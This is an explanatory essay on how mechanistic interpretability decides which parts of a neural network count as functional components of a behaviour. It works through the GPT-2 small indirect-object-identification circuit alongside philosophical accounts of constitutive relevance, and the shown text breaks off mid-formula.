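# How to tell which parts of a neural network are its functional components

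## What are the parts of a neural network, and why is it unclear which are its components?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the numbers that govern those steps, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are right often enough. The finished network may translate, write code or recognise dogs, but its makers cannot say how it does so, because training produces no description of what the numbers are for.

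Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out how neural networks produce their answers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare it to reverse engineering a compiled binary into source code that a person can read. This work has to begin by dividing the network into parts. An engine is easy to divide because an engineer designed each piece to do a job. The designers of a neural network choose how many layers it has and how to connect them, but training determines what each piece does. Their list of parts is therefore accurate but may be a poor guide to how the network arrives at a particular answer.

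### What a transformer consists of

The smallest piece on that list is the *neuron*. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's *activation*. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input. Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a *layer*. A layer's activations make up a vector, a list of numbers which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

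Most work in the field concerns *transformers*, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It begins by looking up a vector for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. "Layer" here means a pair of blocks: an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for "multi-layer perceptron"). Each block computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back onto them. The running total is the *residual stream*. If h₀ is the vector at the start, and aₖ and mₖ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer k, the stream after n layers is

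hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that this sum lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from separate pieces. The sum is a little misleading, though. Each block computes its entry from the total so far, so a change to a₁ can alter every later entry.

An attention block divides further into *attention heads*, which run in parallel and move information between tokens. At each position in the text, a head computes how much weight to put on each position up to that point, transforms the stream's vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the stream at the current position. The usual formula concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to computing each head's output separately and adding the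 outputs, so each head has its own term in the sum. An MLP block processes each position separately. It feeds the vector at that position into a hidden layer of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and a second set of weights turns their activations back into a vector of the stream's size.

After the last layer, one more multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its *logit*. The model then exponentiates the logits and scales the results to sum to one, which gives its probabilities for the next token.

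### Mary, John and the logit difference

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a small transformer, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

The *logit difference* measures how well the model does. It is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Because probabilities come from exponentiated logits, a difference of d makes "Mary" eᵈ times as probable as "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since much of the rest went to words other than the two names.

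The gap between those last two figures shows what the logit difference leaves out. A head that detected that a name should come next, and raised the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally, would help the model complete the sentence without changing the logit difference. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which pieces seem to matter.

### The candidate units

Researchers have tried to divide networks into parts at many scales. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys most of the options in the table below; the last row comes from Elhage and colleagues.

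| Unit | What it is | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer or block | A whole attention block, MLP block or pair | So few that one can test them all | Does many jobs at once |
| Attention head | One of the parallel movers of information | Few, and handles relations between tokens | Its output is a long vector; most heads do several things |
| Neuron | One activation in a layer | Easy to list and to change singly | Often responds to unrelated things |
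| Set of neurons | Several neurons at once | Captures joint work | n neurons form 2ⁿ possible sets |
| Direction | A weighted mix of a layer's activations | Can match a concept that no neuron matches | Infinitely many; the mixing weights are not in the network |
| Subspace or curve | Several directions at once, such as a circle for the days of the week | Holds what one direction cannot | Harder to find |
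| Learned feature | A direction that a second, helper network has learned to pick out | Often easier to describe | The helper network only approximates the original |
| Piece of the weights | For example, the weights that set where a head looks, apart from those that set what it copies | The same for every input | Leaves open which inputs put it to use |

Unlike a neuron, which is an actual step in the program, a direction is a mathematical construction. But the coordinates of the residual stream are no less arbitrary than any other set of axes. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that connects to it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour and entirely different coordinates. In the hidden layer of an MLP block, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which singles out the neurons' axes. Such a set of axes is called a *privileged basis*.

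The choice of units can affect the results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that would reproduce how a Llama model makes verbs agree with their subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). Sets of hidden-layer neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates, although only one matrix multiplication separates the two.

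### Why the designers' parts may not be the working parts

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated things. The standard example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that these share and found none. The neuron detects whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. When one polysemantic neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

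*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, cites an attempt to explain each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 using short explanations written by GPT-4. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half the variation in the neuron's activity. This result may overstate how common polysemantic neurons are, because GPT-4 is an old model by now and a failed explanation can be the explainer's fault. A commenter on the essay imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. It goes up with heat and also when two gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that it is polysemantic.

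The converse of polysemanticity is *distributed representation*, in which one concept is spread over many neurons. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that cleanly detects cars by their wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal is spread across a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this *superposition* and suggested that it saves space, because later layers can tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together. Superposition is geometrically possible because an n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

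Superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity, but the essay's main point is that there are others. For example, a network might hold fewer concepts than it has neurons, but store them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. A suitable rotation would then give each concept its own axis. No rotation could do this under superposition, because the network would hold more concepts than it has dimensions.

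Either way, the effect of removing a neuron is hard to interpret. Removing one of those dog neurons damages the dog signal and a fraction of the car signal, but leaves most of the car signal intact elsewhere. The measured effect therefore combines damage to both signals. Moving to larger architectural units does not obviously help. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that heads are polysemantic too, that whole layers appear too coarse, and that some representations may span several layers.

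However, the case against neurons has weakened lately. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 of them to reproduce the agreement behaviour almost perfectly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly are about as uniform in meaning as those of a learned feature, and that the mixed meanings come from its weaker activations. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that do the same job across many texts. Groups of at most 128 neurons could account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of fresh prompts. Even by this lenient standard, about 90% of prompts were left uncovered. The search may have missed groups, and much of the computation may not run through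 small sets of neurons at all. Learned features have a different problem, which is that they do not give a unique way of dividing up the network's activity, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes.

### Part, component, importance

Papers in this field call almost any unit a "component". Wang and colleagues use the word for neurons and heads in general, whether or not they help to produce "Mary", and Mueller and colleagues concede in a footnote that their own use of it for these units is imprecise. Other key words are ambiguous too. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four meanings of "mechanistic". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that "feature" sometimes means a thing inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture.

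We can call any candidate piece of the network a *unit* before making any claim about what it does, and reserve *component* for a unit that contributes to a stated behaviour and so belongs to the mechanism for it. The stated behaviour is called the *characteristic behaviour*. In the running example, it is a preference for the name that appears only once. A component's *role* is the operation it performs to help produce that behaviour, such as copying a name to the end of the sentence. These definitions let us separate three questions.

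A neural network's architecture determines what its parts are. Each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads is a part, for example, and we can tell this without running the model.

Whether a head is a component depends on which behaviour is being explained. Wang and colleagues included 26 of the 144 heads in their proposed mechanism for choosing "Mary". The other 118 are also parts of the network, and any of them may be a component of the mechanism for another behaviour.

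A unit's measured importance depends on the inputs used and on the state of the rest of the network. One group that Shilov and colleagues found consists of six neurons, spread over six layers, that favour words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The team set all six to zero on prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in the model's predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. The median was 4.99, compared with close to zero for six random neurons. When the team kept the six, plus four others that rank high across a large share of all text, and zeroed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053. Yet removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so a test that removed neurons one at a time and kept those with large effects would have rejected all six. Even removing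 the whole group had little effect on some prompts, such as "to give you an", after which the model still predicts "example".

The role of most of GPT-2 small's 12 MLP blocks in completing the Mary sentence is still unsettled. Wang and colleagues found that the model could lose any one block except the first and still do well at picking the right name, but that it failed when they removed all eleven after the first. Some of those eleven may be components of the mechanism for choosing "Mary", or they may keep the residual stream in a state that the attention heads need for any task. Removing them would cause the same drop in performance in both cases, so the drop doesn't show which explanation is right.

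## What makes a part a component of a mechanism?

The puzzle about GPT-2's MLP blocks is familiar in the philosophy of science. Stopping a person's heart will stop them doing a crossword, but the heart is not part of how people solve crosswords. Philosophers have spent decades trying to separate the parts that belong in the explanation of a behaviour from those that are merely inside the system that produces it. Their usual examples are worms, hearts and kidneys, but their arguments depend little on whether the system is alive.

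Robert Cummins gave an influential answer in *Functional Analysis* (1975). On his view, we explain a complicated capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities of the parts and showing how these combine. For example, a factory can build cars because each station on the assembly line can do one small job and the jobs happen in the right order. A part's function is whatever it can do that we use in the explanation.

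A part's function therefore depends on which capacity is being explained. The heart's function is to pump when we are explaining how the circulatory system carries oxygen around the body, but to make noise when we are explaining why the system throbs audibly. Cummins accepted this and added that some analyses are more valuable than others. A good one explains a sophisticated capacity through much simpler capacities of a different kind that fit together in an intricate way. The analysis of the throbbing does badly on all these criteria.

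### Functional parts

Mizoguchi and Borgo (2017), in *A Preliminary Study of Functional Parts as Roles*, turned a similar idea into a definition. If B is one of the behaviours of a thing A, a functional part for B is a part of A that, once installed, behaves in a way that contributes to B. The part must be installed because an engine on a workbench contributes nothing to the car's motion.

The definition excludes some things a device needs to work. A boiler needs water, but the water is what the boiler acts on, so it is not a functional part. Mizoguchi and Borgo say the same of the air in an electric fan and the rails under a train. They do count the oil in an oil radiator as a functional part, because the oil carries the heat. By the same reasoning, a school's functional parts include its teachers but not its students.

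An attention head easily passes this test if it contributes to the behaviour in question. A direction in the residual stream is harder to classify. It belongs to the vector that the heads and MLP blocks work on, so it could be material that the mechanism processes, like the water in a boiler. But if it carries a name from one layer to the next, it could equally be a component, like the oil that carries heat inside a radiator.

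Toyoshima, Barton and Ethier (2020), in *Functional Parthood*, write the definition as a conjunction:

FP(x, y) = P(x, y) ∧ FR(x, y)

x is a functional part of y if x is a part of y and plays a functional role in it. In this theory, functions are dispositions, which exist even when nothing triggers them, as a glass is fragile even if it never breaks. The function of a heart-muscle cell is to contract, and this disposition is part of the heart's disposition to pump. When a whole exercises its function, at least one of these smaller dispositions must come into play, but not all of them need to, so an idle part can still have a function. A part can also have several functions. A lamp both lights a room and decorates it, but only the lighting matters to someone explaining how the room is lit.

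### Mutual manipulability

None of these definitions comes with a test. Carl Craver tried to supply one in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), a book about what makes explanations in neuroscience good or bad. He distinguishes the ordinary causes of a behaviour from the parts whose activity makes it up, which he calls *constitutively relevant* to it. For example, a roundworm's evolution helps to explain why it backs away from a touch on the head, but evolution came before the behaviour, while the firing of the worm's touch neurons is part of it.

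The test is *mutual manipulability*. A part is constitutively relevant to a system's behaviour if three conditions hold:

1. It is a part of the system.
2. Some ideal intervention on what the part does would change the behaviour.
3. Some ideal intervention on the behaviour would change what the part does.

Neuroscientists run both bottom-up and top-down experiments. In a bottom-up experiment, they destroy a worm's touch neuron and find that the worm no longer backs away from a tap on the head. In a top-down experiment, they tap the worm's head and record the neuron firing.

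Craver wanted the pair of experiments to rule out two kinds of things that could be mistaken for components. A *sterile effect* changes with the behaviour but does nothing to produce it. For example, blood flow in the brain rises when someone performs a mental task, which is what an MRI scanner detects, but according to Craver, preventing the rise would not stop the person performing the task. A *background condition* is necessary for the behaviour but is not a component of its mechanism. For example, a person needs a beating heart to complete a word from its first few letters. The top-down experiment is meant to rule out the heartbeat as a component, since giving someone a word to complete should make no relevant difference to it.

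These exclusions are less secure than they look. Craver's explicit rule is that a part is irrelevant if manipulation fails in both directions, and in each of these cases it fails in only one. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, confirm that one-way cases are indeterminate. Yet Craver's 2007 book treats the blood-flow case as settled by one-way evidence. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue from such passages that Craver needed conditions that were both necessary and sufficient, whatever his official wording. They have a point, because if a good explanation should contain all and only the relevant parts, as Craver holds, there must be a way to show that a part does not belong.

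### The trouble with intervening on a whole

A more serious problem concerns the phrase "ideal intervention", which Craver took from James Woodward's theory of causation. For Woodward, X is a cause of Y if one could change Y by intervening on X, provided the intervention doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X. A drug trial in which the treated patients also get more attention from nurses breaks this rule, because the attention itself might help them.

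Condition 3 asks for an intervention of this sort on the behaviour as a whole. But the worm's backing away consists of neurons firing and muscles contracting. Nobody can change it without changing some of those, just as nobody can change a total without changing one of the numbers that add up to it. In 2016 Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter worked through what such an intervention could be:

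- It changes the behaviour, which then changes the neuron. A whole would then be causing a change in its own part.
- It changes the neuron, which then changes the behaviour. A part would then be causing a change in the whole that contains it.
- It changes both at once. It then reaches the neuron by a route that bypasses the behaviour, which is what Woodward's definition forbids.

Anyone who thinks that a cause must be distinct from its effect has to reject the first two options. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that saying a whole sentence does not cause one to say the first half of it. Craver can't easily disagree, because he and William Bechtel argued in *Top-down Causation without Top-down Causes*, published the same year as the book, that causal relations hold only within a level and never between a whole and its parts. So condition 3 seems to require something impossible. The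 objection may not rule out bottom-up interventions, which Baumgartner and Gebharter allow may exist.

There are two ways to resist this argument. Woodward later relaxed the definition so that an intervention on a whole still counts if it changes the parts that make up the whole. Thomas Blanchard replied that this credits wholes with causal powers that belong to their parts. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, doubts that a mechanism's parts are parts in Lewis's sense. The atoms of a molecule could exist without forming a molecule, so the molecule is more than their sum. But Kistler leaves the matter open, and most recent work accepts that the original test fails.

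### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues responded by treating the behaviour as a process that runs from an input to an output, such as from a tap on the head to a backward movement. An experimenter supplies the input or interferes somewhere in the middle, then takes measurements further along. She never intervenes on the process as a whole, so every intervention is on one stage with respect to a later stage, which Woodward's definition permits.

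The resulting criterion is called *matched interlevel experiments*. It has four conditions, which together are sufficient to establish that a part is constitutively relevant:

1. **Inhibition.** If one supplies the input while blocking the part's activity, the output changes or fails to appear.
2. **Stimulation.** If one sets off the part's activity directly, the output appears.
3. **Activation.** If one supplies the input and the output follows, the part's activity occurs as well.
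4. **Matching.** The activity that one blocks or sets off is of the same kind as the activity observed under condition 3, and its values lie in an overlapping range.

Matching is meant to stop researchers from combining results about different things. Suppose that a neuron fires in bursts when a hair touches a worm, and that the worm turns when an experimenter drives the neuron with a continuous train of 80 pulses a second. Both reports might say that the neuron was "activated", but the word covers two different activities. The mismatch can also be in quantity. Stroking the worm with a hair makes a neuron fire faster but cannot kill it, whereas extreme overstimulation can.

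The same thing could go wrong in a language model. A researcher might multiply a head's output by 50 and find that the model now predicts "Mary". This would satisfy the stimulation condition but show little about what the head normally does if its output never gets that large on real text. Craver and colleagues admit they cannot yet say in general how much overlap is enough.

Behind the test stands a thesis about what constitutive relevance is. A component lies *causally between* the input and the output: the input contributes to producing the component's activity, which contributes to producing the output. The idea goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who in 1956 defined it with probabilities. Roughly, B lies between A and C if

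P(C | B) > P(C | A) and P(C | A and B) = P(C | B)

so that B makes C more likely than A does, and once we know that B happened, learning about A adds nothing. Wesley Salmon objected that an outcome can come about "the hard way". A shot that bounces off the referee's head and into the goal was less likely to go in after hitting the referee, but the bounce is still one of the steps by which it got there. Craver and colleagues therefore define betweenness by a continuous process of production and treat experimental results as evidence for such a process. They leave the exact nature of production unsettled.

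Their theory relies heavily on this distinction between the evidence and what it is evidence for. A part may lie between the input and the output even though an experiment on it fails to show that it does.

### Two kidneys

For example, a healthy person has two kidneys, and both help to regulate plasma osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the liquid part of the blood. Either kidney can do the job alone, so if a surgeon removes one, the other compensates and osmolality stays normal unless the body is under unusual strain.

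Let e(S) be the loss of regulation that follows from removing a set of organs S. In round terms,

e({left}) ≈ 0, e({right}) ≈ 0, e({left, right}) = everything

The inhibition condition fails for each kidney, but both are components because they lie causally between the disturbance and the correction. The left kidney, for example, was filtering blood the whole time, and its activity produced some of the correction in osmolality. Ranking organs by the effect of removing them one at a time would still put it level with the appendix.

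The two zeros also depend on the state of the body. In a patient who has already lost the left kidney, removing the right one costs e({left, right}) − e({left}), which is everything. The right kidney is a component before and after the first operation. Only the effect of removing it has changed. (Networks contain many such redundancies, which a later section covers.)

Success in the matched experiments is sufficient for relevance but not necessary, so they don't settle whether either kidney is relevant. Mutual manipulability doesn't settle it either, because intervening on one kidney doesn't change the behavior of the whole system, even though intervening on the whole changes the kidney. Baumgartner and Casini point to a standard method that does better. Researchers who know the causal paths between an input and an output can block all but one, keep the background steady, and see whether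 the output still responds to the input. Here, they would hold one kidney's activity fixed and test whether the other responds to a change in salt or water and corrects it. To do this, they must already know about the second kidney.

### A test that never gives a negative answer

Baumgartner and Casini mainly object that the new criterion can show that a part is a component but never that it isn't. A part that fails one of the four conditions may be irrelevant, or it may still be a component, as a kidney is. By this criterion, then, it is not yet a mistake to include a part that fails the experiments in an explanation of the worm.

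They find this especially awkward in the debate over extended cognition, the view that objects outside the body can be parts of a person's mind. One philosopher has used the criterion to argue that a wearable holographic display is part of its wearer's thinking about protein structures. Opponents of the view could never use it to show that the display is not part of that thinking, so it cannot be a neutral test.

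Besides their experiments, Craver and colleagues mention timing, anatomy and patterns of correlation as evidence, any of which might rule a part out. In a transformer, researchers know the complete wiring, so they can rule out some parts without an experiment. A head in the last layer cannot affect the next-word prediction if it writes to an earlier position in the text, since no later layer will read what it wrote. But the wiring excludes very little else, because most heads have some route to the output. To rule out one of those heads, researchers need another criterion that some connected heads could fail.

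Baumgartner and Casini also argue that "causally between" is ambiguous. It might mean only that a causal path runs from the input through the part to the output. In that case, either the inhibition or the stimulation experiment is superfluous, and matching serves no purpose. Or it might mean that some actual change in the input can travel all the way along the path. A path can exist even if no change can do this. For example, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain level makes hair grow. If the drug cannot bring testosterone down to that level, there is a path from the drug to the hair, but the drug's effect never reaches the hair.

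On this more demanding reading, a part can pass all four conditions without ever passing anything on. Baumgartner and Casini construct an example in which an input can affect an output through either of two intermediate parts, Φ and Ω, and the links involving Φ depend on the background:

| Background | Does the input affect Φ? | Does Φ affect the output? | Condition that Φ passes there |
|---|---|---|---|
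| 1 | No, Φ is always on | Yes, along with Ω | Inhibition |
| 2 | No | Yes | Stimulation |
| 3 | Yes | No, Ω alone decides | Activation |

Φ's two links never both work in the same background, so the input never influences the output through Φ. A researcher who ran each experiment in a different background would still count Φ as a component. The activities would even match, because Φ can only be on or off. The published criterion does not require running every experiment in the same background, though that seems like the natural fix.

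The example is artificial, but researchers who study language models face the same problem, because each prompt is a new background. If a head responds to repeated names in one set of sentences and influences the answer in another, these two findings don't show that it carries information about repeated names to the answer in either set.

### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, first published in 2017, bases its definition of a component on the reason mutual manipulability fails. Nobody can change a behaviour without changing some of the parts that make it up, so perhaps the components are just the parts that nobody can avoid changing when they change the behaviour.

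According to this *No De-Coupling* theory, a part is a component of a behaviour if and only if it belongs to a set that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood.** The activities of the set's members are parts of the behaviour in space and time.
- **Coupling.** Every cause of the behaviour that researchers have considered also affects at least one member of the set.
- **Minimality.** No member is redundant. If one dropped any of them, some cause of the behaviour would miss the set.
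- **No De-Coupling.** The coupling survives however many further causes researchers bring in.

Both kidneys count as components because each belongs to some minimal set, though perhaps not the same one. The conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, so a part that fails them is not a component. The theory also distinguishes constitution from causation, as Craver originally wanted. To show that X causes Y, one needs to find a suitable intervention, whereas to claim constitution is to claim that a certain kind of intervention does not exist.

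Serban and Holm (2020), in *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments*, argue that No De-Coupling fits the way biologists study memory better than mutual manipulability does. Researchers can never try every cause, so they infer that a coupling is unbreakable after many failed attempts to break it. Showing that a part is not a component is harder. Finding a cause of the phenomenon that doesn't affect a set of parts rules out only that set, and the part might belong to another. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 2¹⁴⁴ sets, or about 2 × 10⁴³, so nobody will rule out a head by checking them all.

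In 2020 the pair and Beate Krickel published a related proposal, which requires an intervention that directly changes at most one activity at each level below the behaviour. Kistler objects that this is rarely possible in living things. A harsh touch activates several of the worm's sensory neurons at once, and within each neuron many channel molecules change shape together. The proposal also has difficulty with the later links in a chain, because an intervention at the start reaches them only through the earlier ones.

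### Whether constitution is anything more than causation

If a component is whatever lies causally between an input and an output, philosophers may not need a special notion of constitution. Şerban (2026) concludes in *Rethinking interlevel experiments* that they don't. She argues that the 2021 criterion avoids incoherence only by replacing wholes and parts with a sequence of causes. She reviews classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse by which neurons signal, and argues that those meeting the criterion establish that one thing mediates between two others and don't require a constitutive interpretation as well. She thinks mechanistic explanation can do without constitution, since its strength has always been untangling causes at many scales.

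Kistler objects that the same reduction can be repeated at every lower level. Each link in the chain between tap and movement is itself a mechanism with an input and an output, so one can replace the neuron with a chain of molecular events, each molecular event with a chain of smaller ones, and so on. This leaves a single chain of fundamental physical activities, with "neuron" and "worm" as labels for stretches of it. Kistler calls this mechanistic nihilism and thinks it conflicts with laboratory practice, because biologists prod whole worms and record from whole neurons. Craver and colleagues would reject the charge, since they insist that the whole process is at a higher level than its stages. Kistler answers that the whole process has no relations of its own in their causal model.

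Kistler's alternative has two steps. Researchers first collect causal results with tools suited to each level, such as a probe about the size of the worm's head for the touch and an electrode for the neuron. This gives a small causal model for each suspected component. They then combine these models and add a constitutive link if a part lies inside the system and its activity falls between the input and the output in time. Kistler calls this a raw sketch, and it has at least one problem. He counts something as a component if and only if experiments show it to be an effect of the input, a cause of the output and an intermediary between them. A kidney would meet that standard only if the experimenters also disabled the other kidney.

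Neural network researchers can probably accept Şerban's conclusion. Mueller and colleagues already call their candidate units "mediators", and most experiments in this field test whether a unit passes something on from the prompt to the answer. Kistler's worry also applies here to some extent, since a head is made of weights and an MLP block is made of neurons, and a result about the block does not automatically hold for any neuron in it. But researchers would run the same experiments whether they called the link between block and neuron constitution or just a convenient grouping.

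### Parts that only hold things steady

One disagreement that does affect the list of components is whether to include *standing conditions*, which have to stay as they are for the mechanism to work. An example is a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that joins the two pedal arms. Without it, pushing on the pedals wouldn't move the bicycle. But pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it.

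Craver and colleagues count the bracket as a component that their experiments cannot detect, and say that every known mechanism has parts like it. In the 2007 book, by contrast, the test was supposed to exclude background conditions such as the heartbeat. Baumgartner and Casini reply that something the input does not affect cannot lie causally between the input and the output. They add that if standing conditions count, so do gravity, mild weather and the friction of the road. Admitting only parts of the bicycle would exclude these, but the 2021 theory had dropped the bicycle from its account of the behaviour and kept only the process. Under No De-Coupling the bracket is not a component. Kistler agrees with Craver and colleagues that standing conditions can be components, but holds that the usual experiments can identify them too. It is hard to see how, since his own rule requires that the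 input affect a component.

A neural network has a clear boundary, so one can include its standing conditions in a mechanism without also including conditions outside the network, but the boundary doesn't settle whether to include them. If most of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks only keep the residual stream usable, they would be outside the mechanism for choosing "Mary" on Craver's 2007 account but part of it on Craver's 2021 account.

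Either way, researchers can test whether a block is a standing condition for this behaviour. They can change which of the two names the sentence repeats, so that the right answer flips, and check whether the block's output changes in a way that influences the choice. If it doesn't, the block is a standing condition for the choice of name, roughly like the bracket on the bicycle. The same block might still be a full component of the mechanism for another behaviour, such as predicting that the next word will be a name.

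## How do researchers identify components by what they contribute to a behaviour?

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study a complex AI system much as biologists study an organism. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) divides the work into decomposition, which breaks a mechanism into parts and operations, and localization, which matches the operations to the parts.

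A researcher states the behaviour, then collects inputs that show it and closely matched inputs that do not. She chooses a measure, proposes a role for each unit and tests the predictions that follow. The result is a *circuit*, a set of units and connections that she proposes as the mechanism. The best-known example is the circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 for sentences like the one about Mary and John. They call the task *indirect object identification*, because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". Researchers have kept returning to this circuit, so its weaknesses are unusually well documented.

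### The behaviour, the prompts and the measure

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Each template comes in two orders. In ABBA sentences the right answer comes first ("Mary and John … John … Mary"), and in BABA sentences it comes second ("John and Mary … John … Mary"). For comparison, they also filled the templates with three different names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". These sentences have no obvious answer because no name repeats.

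They removed a head by replacing its output with the head's average output over the three-name sentences, a method called *mean ablation*. This erases the head's information about which name repeats but preserves anything the two kinds of sentence have in common. Setting the output to zero gave noisier results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's average output.

Using mean ablation and the logit difference excludes some units. Mean ablation preserves the signal from any head that only indicates that a name should come next, and the logit difference would miss such a head anyway. The choice of measure also affects how well the model appears to perform. GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy on the task at about 80%.

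### Tracing the circuit backwards

If the team had only recorded what each head attends to, the evidence would have been weak, because information can be present in a network without affecting its answer. Millière and Buckner illustrate this in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* by imagining someone throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could work out the word from the ripples, but the word has no effect on what the pond does.

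Wang and colleagues therefore intervened on the model, starting at the output and working back. Their method, *path patching*, is a form of *activation patching*, which replaces a unit's activation on one input with its activation on another. To find a head's direct effect on the answer, they ran the model on the Mary sentence but replaced that head's output with its output from the three-name version. They held every other head at its original output, so the swap could affect the answer only directly or through MLP blocks.

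Swapping out heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero) caused a large drop in the logit difference. From the end of the prompt, these heads mostly attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. The team guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they took the vector for a name from early in the network, applied a head's weights as if it attended only to that name, and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these heads the *name mover heads*. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of the name they attend to, so swapping them out raised the logit difference.

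The team next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". A head sets its attention by comparing a *query*, computed at the current position, with a *key* at each position up to that point. By patching the paths into the name movers' queries, the team found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend to the second "John". When the team patched these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". Tracing back one step further, the team found heads that operate at the second "John". Some of them attend to the first "John". Others attend to the next word, "went", where an earlier pair of heads has recorded that the previous word was "John".

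Finally, the team removed all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated, and the team added the eight most influential of these to the circuit. This brought it to 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
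| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal, using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
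| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

Four of the heads in the last group behave much like name movers, but two copy both names equally and one mostly copies "John".

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside X.

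*Faithfulness* is the gap between the model's performance and the circuit's, |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small. The gap was 0.46 and the model scored 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. If a model contained two redundant circuits, like the two kidneys, a researcher who found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score. *Completeness* therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit,

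|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, the team could only try a sample. Random subsets and whole groups gave small gaps. But when they built up K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit is therefore incomplete. It is hard to say what is missing, because the subsets that exposed the problem mix heads from several groups.

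*Minimality* requires every head to matter in some situation. For each head v, there should be a set K such that removing v on top of K changes the result:

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

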